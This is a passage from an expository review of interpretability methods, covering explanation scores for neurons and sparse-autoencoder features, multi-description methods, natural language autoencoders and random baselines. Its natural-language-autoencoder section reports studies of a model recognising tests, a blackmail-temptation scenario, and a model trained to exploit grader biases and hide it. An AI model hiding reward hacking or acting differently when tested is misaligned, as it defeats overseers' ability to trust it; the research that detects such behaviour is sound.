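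The new scores made the work affordable. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that GPT-4o mini could write a million explanations for about $160. Checking five passages for each explanation would add $125 with detection or fuzzing, compared with $4,700 for simulation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the explanations alone would cost $3,400. A reliable score needs more than five passages, though. Paulo and colleagues used 200 per feature, which would cost about $5,000 per million features for each kind of score at GPT-4o mini's prices.

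### Neurons made artificially sparse

Detection and fuzzing require a clear difference between active and inactive. Neurons in Gemma and Llama rarely output exactly zero, so almost every passage would count as activating. Paulo and colleagues therefore kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons in a layer on each token and treated the others as off. The table gives the median scores. The untrained autoencoder, whose feature directions are random, serves as a baseline.

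| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features with random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama, 262,000 residual-stream features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
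| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Gemma's features scored well above its neurons, and Llama's neurons scored no better than random directions. In the first version of the paper, the team reported that neurons without a cutoff scored only slightly above the untrained autoencoder. Keeping fewer neurons per token raised their scores, so part of their disadvantage came from being active too often. Neurons still scored below features when only 32 were kept per token, which is close to the number of features that the Gemma autoencoders use.

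The cutoff makes the neurons easier to test, but it also makes whether a neuron counts as active depend on how strongly the other neurons in its layer respond. The same activation can be in the top 32 on one token and outside it on the next, although the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream both times. An explanation of the neuron's own behaviour would be marked wrong on the second token.

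The prompt also asked the explainer for a short description and told it not to list possible explanations. That suits features with one meaning better than neurons with several, which need a list. Bricken and colleagues had likewise told Claude to be succinct. These experiments therefore measured how well a short phrase describes each unit, which is a narrower question than whether anyone can explain it.

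### What the comparisons say about GPT-2

Alexander's claim about the GPT-2 study included a diagnosis and a remedy, and this evidence supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. In a one-layer model, Gemma and Llama, people and language models found short descriptions more easily for sparse features than for neurons. Features did better in tests of activations and, in the one-layer model, in a test of effects. With the explainers of 2023 and 2024, features were clearly the better choice for a catalogue of short labels that predict when each unit is active.

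It is harder to say how much features would have improved OpenAI's results, because the scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's average of 0.15 is a correlation for MLP neurons. Cunningham and colleagues used nearly the same method, but on a much smaller model, mostly on the residual stream, and with a weaker simulator. Bricken and colleagues used rank correlation, while fuzzing and detection measure accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

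Paulo and colleagues ran simulation on 100 features, which gives the closest thing to a common scale for comparing features with neurons. The median score was about 0.3 when Claude or Llama wrote the explanations and 0.36 when a person did. That is about twice OpenAI's figure for neurons, though it comes from a different model and different test passages. It is also far below the maximum of 1. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether many features still have several meanings or the explainer and simulator do badly even with units that have only one.

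The best evidence for the diagnosis is Jermyn's median score of 0 for neurons. Jermyn read examples from the whole activation range and was not limited by what GPT-4 could notice. But this was one person's judgement of neurons in a tiny model. A transformer with only 512 neurons to represent English, code and dozens of other languages may mix more concepts in each neuron than a large model does. In larger models, Gurnee and colleagues had found middle-layer neurons that seemed to respond to a single context.

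The comparisons also don't separate two differences between features and neurons. Features respond to fewer kinds of text, and they are active far less often. On the random passages in Bricken and colleagues' test, the average feature was at zero on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on 54%. A unit that is active on almost half of all tokens is hard to describe in a phrase, whether it mixes unrelated concepts or tracks one broad property. The top-32 cutoff addresses this only partly, and none of these studies tested whether letting the explainer write longer descriptions of the same neurons would close the gap.

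None of these teams tested Alexander's claim directly. A direct test would mean training autoencoders on the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, running OpenAI's method on the resulting features, and comparing their scores with those of the original 307,200 neurons.

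## 2024 to 2026: other ways to explain mixed neurons

With a sparse autoencoder, the explainer describes sparse features instead of neurons. Other researchers kept the neurons and changed the explanations. Some searched harder for one good description of each neuron, and others wrote several for each. By 2026, a team at Anthropic had trained a model to describe a whole activation vector in words instead of explaining separate units.

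### A better explainer for the same neurons

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept the outline of OpenAI's procedure but changed the explainer and the simulator.

Their most effective change was to generate many descriptions of each neuron and keep the highest-scoring one. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, read 10 to 20 of the neuron's top excerpts and proposed a description. The team repeated this with different selections of excerpts, then scored every candidate on text that GPT-4o-mini had not been shown.

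One neuron in the last layer shows why this helps. Its top excerpts include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian paragraph about data sets, a Linux bug report and an Italian passage about black holes. Four of the five candidate descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including one about technical information and official documentation. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", and scored 0.86. The neuron seems to respond mostly to a piece of spelling, though it would look badly polysemantic if judged by the topics of its excerpts.

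If each candidate has a 10% chance of capturing such a pattern, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 candidates will. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the winning descriptions of 2,000 neurons. The fine-tuned explainer did as well with 50 candidates as the original did with about 150. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores, possibly because it made the candidates more alike.

Scoring so many candidates with a large simulator would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly. The database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. Llama's neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, so the database describes the two separately for each neuron. One neuron had its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

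The team compared its descriptions of 100 random neurons with a human expert's. The expert, one of the authors, was chosen from four people for consistently scoring highest, and could revise each description after checking its score. The fine-tuned simulator and a larger Llama model that followed OpenAI's 2023 prompt each scored both sets of descriptions.

| Description written by | Fine-tuned simulator | Prompted simulator |
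|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, best of 25 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons had averaged 0.15. The table doesn't support crediting the whole increase to a better explainer, because the same descriptions of the same neurons score 0.61 or 0.38 depending on the simulator. The researchers warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that no person would see, so 0.38 is the fairer figure to compare with 0.15.

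Even that comparison is loose, because the two tests used different models and text. Transluce also took 20 of every 25 scoring excerpts from the neuron's strongest activations, while OpenAI took half. Choi and colleagues also tried OpenAI's prompt layout with the ordinary GPT-4o-mini. That layout scored lower than their own but still above 0.15, so some of the increase probably came from the model and the text. Human scores rose as well, from 0.18 for OpenAI's contractors to 0.34 for Transluce's expert, who had the advantage of seeing the scores.

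The explainer was therefore partly responsible for the low scores in 2023, but measuring its effect would require running both methods on the same neurons. The low average made neurons look harder to describe than they are. In several of Llama's layers, the scores formed two clusters, which suggests that a single description fits some neurons well but not others.

These scores provide little information about weaker activations, where most of the mixing may be. While using the descriptions to investigate Llama's mistakes, the team found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

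### Several descriptions per neuron

If such a neuron really has a second meaning, it needs a second description. To write one, a method first has to sort the neuron's examples into groups, and the grouping depends heavily on how the method measures similarity.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sort examples by meaning. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations. A separate language model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into five groups. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes what the 20 most activating excerpts in each group have in common.

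OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2's last layer as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include one for numbers and time periods and another for indefinite articles, which Kopf and colleagues present as hidden polysemanticity. But "a" and "three" both indicate how many of something there are, so these two descriptions may be parts of one broader meaning.

To score a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The researchers run these and 1,000 random texts through the model and record the neuron's average activation on each. The score is the share of pairs in which the fitting text activates the neuron more than the random one:

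AUC = (pairs in which the fitting text has the higher activation) / (all pairs)

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the results for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

| Descriptions per neuron | Best description | Average description |
|---|---|---|
| One, by GPT-4 in 2023 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One, by PRISM | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three, by PRISM | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Five, by PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
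| Ten, by PRISM | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The paper's main result is an average score of 0.85 for the best of five descriptions. Picking the best after the test inflates the score, because each description is another chance to do well by luck. With only ten texts per description, the best of five descriptions unrelated to the neuron would still score about 0.61 on average, assuming the texts varied independently.

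PRISM's single description scored 0.11 higher than GPT-4's, though with 60 neurons the margins of error overlap. This is further evidence that the 2023 descriptions could have been better. The average score falls as PRISM lists more descriptions, which means that many of the extra ones don't pick out text that activates the neuron. Kopf and colleagues attribute this to the clustering, which splits coherent patterns into fragments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five descriptions averaged 0.52, barely above chance, although the best of them averaged 0.71.

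PRISM's scores were lower for sparse autoencoder features than for neurons. The best of five descriptions averaged 0.57 for features in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.54 for features in Gemma. Kopf and colleagues conclude that descriptions of neurons are more reliable, while Paulo and colleagues had found the opposite. The scoring may explain much of the difference. The paper's formula counts a tie as a failure, and a rare feature will often tie because it is at zero on both texts. Averaging over a long text also dilutes the activation of a feature that fires on a single word.

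A second score measures how polysemantic a neuron is by averaging the similarity between its five descriptions, so a low score means many meanings. Seven people rated the descriptions of eight neurons and features, and their ratings broadly agreed with the score. One GPT-2 neuron got 0.40 from a person and 0.38 from PRISM. By this measure, the Gemma features came closest to having a single meaning.

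This score's accuracy is limited by how well the method sorts the text. Transluce's "ab" neuron would probably score as highly polysemantic, because a method that groups text by topic would separate the shareholders' notice from the bug report and the passage about black holes.

Alex Foote's *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) avoids this by sorting examples according to how they activate the neuron. Foote's method keeps the products of the stream vector **x** and the neuron's key **k** separate instead of adding them up:

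**e** = (x₁k₁, x₂k₂, …, xₙkₙ)

Suppose the key is (1, 1) and two inputs have the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3). Both give an activation of 3, but their embeddings are perpendicular, so the method puts them in different groups. It groups passages on unrelated topics together if they activate the neuron through the same entries. Foote applied the method to the smallest GPT-2. The embeddings come from the model's own vectors and weights, so they don't depend on another model's measure of text similarity.

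*NeuronScope* groups descriptions instead of examples. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, first writes long descriptions that include every plausible pattern. A second prompt splits these into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions that mean nearly the same thing. GPT-4o then rewrites one description from each group for up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new ones, and the method keeps the best.

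The method produced about five descriptions per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting raised the average scores in each layer by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. The only numerical comparison is with the same method without rewriting, so it doesn't show whether several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. The test used the 200 neurons in each layer that activate most often, which may not be typical.

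The number of descriptions a neuron receives is a poor guide to the number of meanings it has. For one Llama neuron, *NeuronScope* found three groups that could all be described as "odd spelling": common words with altered spelling, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. It gave another neuron separate descriptions for the town of Rolla, for towns known for a particular institution, and for towns anywhere in the world. Transluce's method had described that neuron as responding to certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Pullman and Stillwater, that often appear near the name of a university. If that description is right, it is more precise than the three from *NeuronScope*.

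### What a list of meanings leaves out

A good list of a neuron's meanings still helps readers avoid assuming, as they might from a single label, that the neuron has only one. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to Korean text and to academic citations will not be surprised when it activates on a bibliography. However, a plain list doesn't show how strongly each meaning activates the neuron.

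*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng (2024), adds this information. It describes neurons in image models as weighted sums of concepts:

a ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

Here cᵢ is how strongly concept i is present in the image, and wᵢ is its weight. A neuron might have a weight of 4 for cats and 3 for car fronts. The explanation predicts an activation of 4 for a clear picture of a cat, 3 for a car, and 7 for a cat sitting on a car. Oikarinen and Weng argued that such explanations are necessary because a neuron's highest activations account for very little of its total effect, and its weaker activations often come from quite different images.

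The weights help a reader predict the activation from the input, but are much less useful for inferring the input from the activation. An activation of 3 could mean a car, or a cat that is partly out of view.

A reader can often tell which of a neuron's meanings applies by looking at the input, since it is obvious whether a passage is in Korean. But researchers most want to read a model's internals when they can't tell from the text, for example when they suspect deception. If a neuron responds to legal language on 950 tokens and to deception on 50, a deception alarm triggered by that neuron would be wrong 19 times out of 20, even with a perfect list of the neuron's meanings.

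The model's later layers have the same problem, but they can solve it by reading many neurons together, as with Gurnee and colleagues' three "social security" neurons. Separate lists of each neuron's meanings don't show what such a combination means, or which of the possible links between two neurons' meanings matters on a given token.

### Putting a whole vector into words

The pattern across all the units determines the meaning on a particular token. A natural language autoencoder describes this pattern directly, usually in a few short paragraphs. It takes the residual stream as input, so it works without interpreting individual neurons.

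Nobody knows in advance what a vector encodes, so there is no correct description to train on. In *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic instead trained a second model to reconstruct the vector from its description. The idea is that a description with enough information to rebuild the vector must have captured something about it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the two models the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the vectors come from. Training repeats four steps:

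1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its vector **h** at one token.
2. The verbalizer receives **h** in place of a word in its prompt and writes several descriptions.
3. The reconstructor reads each description, without seeing **h**, and produces a vector **h**′.
4. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

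The loss is the average squared error, as for a sparse autoencoder but without the sparsity penalty:

L = ‖**h** − **h**′‖²

The verbalizer has to learn by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), because the words it writes don't change smoothly as its weights change. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector.

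An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received such a vector in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the guesses. After the warm start, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and the main training raised this to between 60% and 80%. The main training also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language.

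### What the descriptions revealed

The researchers first tested the descriptions on questions with known answers. For three Claude models, answers based on the descriptions improved as training went on, though some gains were small. On one classification task, for example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would also do well on these questions, so the results mainly show that training helps.

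A rhyming experiment tested whether a description matches something the model uses. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally ends with "rabbit". The description already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. At a high enough strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

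Descriptions are most valuable when the text gives no sign of what is happening inside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

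They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were counted, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned the suspicion in its own words. Only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work were counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The method can also miss many cases. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model's own writing did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

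In the hardest test, an AI agent had to work out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this version on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed biases in the systems that grade AI answers during training. They had then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a grader.

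The verbalizer had an unusual advantage here, because it started as a copy of the altered model and so had already learned about the invented study. When a description named the study, the information may have come from the vector or from what the verbalizer had already learned. An auditor can use the information either way, but it helps explain the vector only if it came from the vector. There is some evidence that it did, because an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the grader, even though it had presumably learned the same information.

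### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

The verbalizer also produces false claims. In the rhyme experiment, it quoted an earlier line that was not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from the MATS research training programme in summer 2026, reports how often claims by Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were true of the text. Claims about the general theme were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about particular people or things and 24% for finer details.

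Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were usually related to the text, such as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty. Claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for themes and repetition. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to identify which claims were false.

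Another worry is that the two models might learn to pass each other hidden information in ordinary-looking words. Rephrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' overt meaning.

The MATS project tested more directly whether a description has to be true to be useful for reconstruction. It trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied only the guesses that Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and carried no information about the vector.

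In another version, Claude wrote guesses that were related to the text but false. The table compares the finished autoencoder with one that had a normal warm start.

| Warm start | Variance explained | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt the vectors almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one wrote was false. The false guesses usually still quoted the text's last word correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with the last word, explained 67% of the variance. False claims may also help if they vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn.

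Sparse autoencoders can also rebuild vectors well from the wrong directions, but they have a sparsity penalty to discourage this. A natural language autoencoder's loss has no term that penalizes false descriptions, so whether its descriptions are true depends heavily on the warm start. The MATS experiments used a small model, a fifth of the usual number of documents, and descriptions of at most 150 tokens. Larger models may do better. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced far more true claims, even though it explained only 61% of the variance.

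The method also has practical limits. The main training for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

A neuron description such as "times of day" predicts when the neuron will be active on new text, and a simulator can test even a poor description this way. A natural language autoencoder describes one vector at one token, so its description doesn't offer such a prediction. The description also doesn't show which part of the vector led to which claim, or how the model computed any of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they checked by other methods.

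Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved in this direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gave priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their internal activity matters more. Explaining the mechanisms completely had proved difficult, but translating activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic was already building monitors on such translation tools, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

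## 2025 to 2026: does a readable feature show how the model works?

Researchers want sparse autoencoders to show how a model works, as well as to describe its activity in readable terms. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the features should be the units that the model computes with. An explanation score only measures how well a short phrase predicts when a feature is active, so a high score does not show that the model uses the feature. For example, a feature could track Korean text perfectly even if no later layer used it.

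Running the whole procedure on an untrained network is one way to separate whether a feature is readable from whether it shows how the model works. Any readable features found there cannot come from learned computation.

### Networks with random weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which destroyed everything it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code, and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense.

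The median automated activation score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one, because a feature that responds to only one token, such as "span", is trivial to describe and test. Among features that responded to more than one token, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as neurons. The test of which tokens a feature promotes did separate the two models, with Claude's median accuracy at 74% for the trained model and 50%, no better than guessing, for the shuffled one.

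Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on deeper models. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at many layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the token embeddings. They also ran a control in which a token got a new random vector each time it occurred, so nothing in the input was consistent.

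A Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and then used its explanations in the fuzzing test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped at most layers, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The trained and random models had different features. In one random network, a feature at layer 20 responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. To measure how common such features were, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent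 more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for the readable features in random networks. The first is that language is already sparse, since most words are rare, and a random network preserves this. Suppose the input vector is a sum of a few feature directions, **x** = D**z**, where **z** is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

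W**x** = (WD)**z**

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can still find those features. The residual stream makes this easier because it carries each token's starting vector through every layer. The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When the researchers passed data through a small random MLP, even data with no sparse structure became easier to rebuild from a few features. They found some evidence for both explanations but did not decide between them.

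Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 experiment as evidence that automated scores can distinguish trained networks from random ones. That experiment's appendix reports the reverse for activation scores, so the two studies agree more than the citation suggests. In both, random networks produced mainly single-token features, which was not visible in the average score. The studies show that an average explanation score would look much the same if the features of trained models were artefacts, but they do not show that those features are artefacts.

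### Dictionaries with random directions

Another control keeps the trained language model and randomises parts of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained everything else. In another they instead fixed the input vectors, which determine what activates each feature, at random values. In a third they trained the feature directions but kept each one's overlap with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

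They compared these versions with a normal autoencoder on several standard tests. The probing test measures how accurately the single best feature detects some property, such as positive sentiment. The editing test replaces some feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

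| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Input vectors fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The explanation scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near random values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders and that current tests cannot show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

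The table supports a weaker version of this. The claim of a match takes the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches on all of them. The autoencoder that does best overall is also much less random than it sounds. A direction **d** with an overlap of 0.8 with its random start **r** can be written as

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**

where **u** is any direction perpendicular to **r**. Training can choose **u** freely, so every feature can have an overlap of about 0.6 with whatever direction would be most useful. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically overlap by about 0.02. The researchers calculate that a random start has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given true feature, but a feature doesn't have to be that close to be useful.

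The autoencoder explained much less of the variance when the directions were actually fixed. Its editing score of 0.55 is also poor, since an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. Fixing the input vectors also made the explanations worse, and only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7.

The probing result is harder to dismiss. Fixed random directions scored 0.69, not significantly below the trained autoencoder's 0.72 over three training runs. The test selects one feature from tens of thousands, and a dictionary that large probably contains a feature that tracks almost any common property. In a later layer, the trained autoencoder's lead was clearer: it scored 0.81, against 0.76 for the best baseline.

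### Why rare features score well

The standard explanation score also favours features just for being rarely active. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, scores explanations by detection, using a mix of passages that activate the feature and random passages.

Suppose a unit is active in a share p of all passages. Its description fits all of those, but it is too broad and fits a share r of passages in total. If half of the test passages activate the unit, a judge who applies the description perfectly makes mistakes only on the other half, and the score is

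score = 1 − (r − p) / (2(1 − p))

The last column of the table gives p/r, the chance that a passage of ordinary text activates the unit if the description fits the passage.

| Passages that activate the unit | Passages that fit the description | Score | Chance that a fitting passage activates the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.995 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.95 | 1% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.94 | 67% |
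| 20% | 40% | 0.88 | 50% |

The description in the second row is wrong 99 times out of 100 when someone uses it to predict activity in ordinary text, yet it scores higher than either description of the frequently active unit. This may explain part of the advantage of features over neurons in the 2024 fuzzing and detection scores. It would also raise the scores of single-token features from a random network.

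*CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark, includes a sparsity penalty in its interpretability score because early experiments had shown that sparsity and interpretability were correlated. Its designers tuned the penalty's size to bring the results closer to those of existing methods. If those methods already reward sparsity, agreement with them is weak evidence that the score measures understanding.

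### One feature or a hundred

Even if the features are real, it is unclear which set is the right one. In what Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting, the number of features that responded to base64 strings grew with the size of the dictionary, from one in their smallest dictionary, with 512 features, to three with 4,096 and many more with 16,384.

The division into three base64 features makes sense. One responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. This distinction helps predict the next token because the tokenizer would usually have merged two consecutive digits into one token, so the token after a digit is probably not another digit. The third feature puzzled the team until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. One of the tokens that activates it most strongly, "ICAgICAg", decodes to six spaces.

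Other splits look less like discoveries. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. A small dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger one has a separate feature for "the" in machine learning writing, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Some features merge as others split, so they do not form a neat tree.

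Bricken and colleagues suggested that there may be an ideal set of very specific features, many of them pointing in similar directions. A small dictionary would then summarize that set, and its exact size would matter less. They also considered the possibility that some features are continuous families, which an autoencoder could divide indefinitely.

The sparsity penalty may cause some of the splitting. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are fully active. Two separate features can reconstruct the vector with a total activation of 2. A single feature for "the" in physics, which points halfway between them, can reconstruct it with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined feature has the lower penalty. Bricken and colleagues thought this might explain some of their features. But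 they suspected that the model does treat many of these combinations separately, because this lets it make sharper predictions than adding the effects of "the" and "physics" would.

The same arithmetic explains feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a more general one. Suppose a model represents a dog as "animal" plus whatever is particular to dogs. An autoencoder can lower its penalty with a "dog" feature that includes the animal direction. The "animal" feature then stays off for dogs but still activates on cats and horses. An explainer would probably label it "animals", and the label would score well unless the test included dogs. Anyone who used the feature to detect mentions of animals would miss every dog. Chanin and colleagues studied absorption in 2025, and Korznikov and colleagues list it among the known faults of sparse autoencoders.

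Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find "canonical" units, meaning features that stop changing once the dictionary is large enough. In the same year, Paulo and Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares dictionaries from different random starts with dictionaries of random directions. When training compute was limited, the reconstruction error could appear to have leveled off while the similarity between the dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level.

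If the features depend on the dictionary's size and random start, a particular feature's existence is weak evidence that the model has a corresponding part. This matters less to someone who only wants a useful description, because two different sets of features can both be accurate, just as a map of countries and a map of provinces can.

### What the features leave out

A set of features can also be readable and miss much of what a layer does. Bricken and colleagues measured this by replacing the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model became at predicting text. They compared this with switching the layer off completely:

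share recovered = (loss with layer off − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with layer off − normal loss)

The main dictionary, with 4,096 features, recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

Both figures are probably inflated. Switching the layer off gives the rest of the model inputs it never saw in training, so almost any reasonable replacement looks good by comparison. The team found that a new transformer trained with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages. The measure also counts everything the features contribute, whether or not anyone can interpret them, and the team thought some features might still have several meanings at low activations.

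The missing part may be mostly rare features. Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as their dictionaries grew, with no sign that they had found them all. Such features barely affect the average loss. If a feature improves the loss by 5 on one token in a million, leaving it out raises the average by 0.000005. A dictionary could therefore recover nearly all of the loss and still lack a feature for something rare but important, such as a model's plan to deceive someone.

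Korznikov and colleagues show how this can happen on artificial data. They generated vectors from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. The most common 7% of features accounted for about half of all activations, so an autoencoder could rebuild much of each vector without learning the rest.

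When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. One of the other designs explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three of the 3,200 directions with an overlap above 0.8. However, the setting is harsher than Gemma's, because the interference on a read-out is typically about 0.45 with 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, and would be about 0.26 with 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its random baselines did nearly as well as the trained version.

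Some of the remainder may not consist of single directions. If the model represents a quantity along a curve or surface, a dictionary can only approximate it with many separate features, and the error will include part of the shape.

### Simple methods on practical tasks

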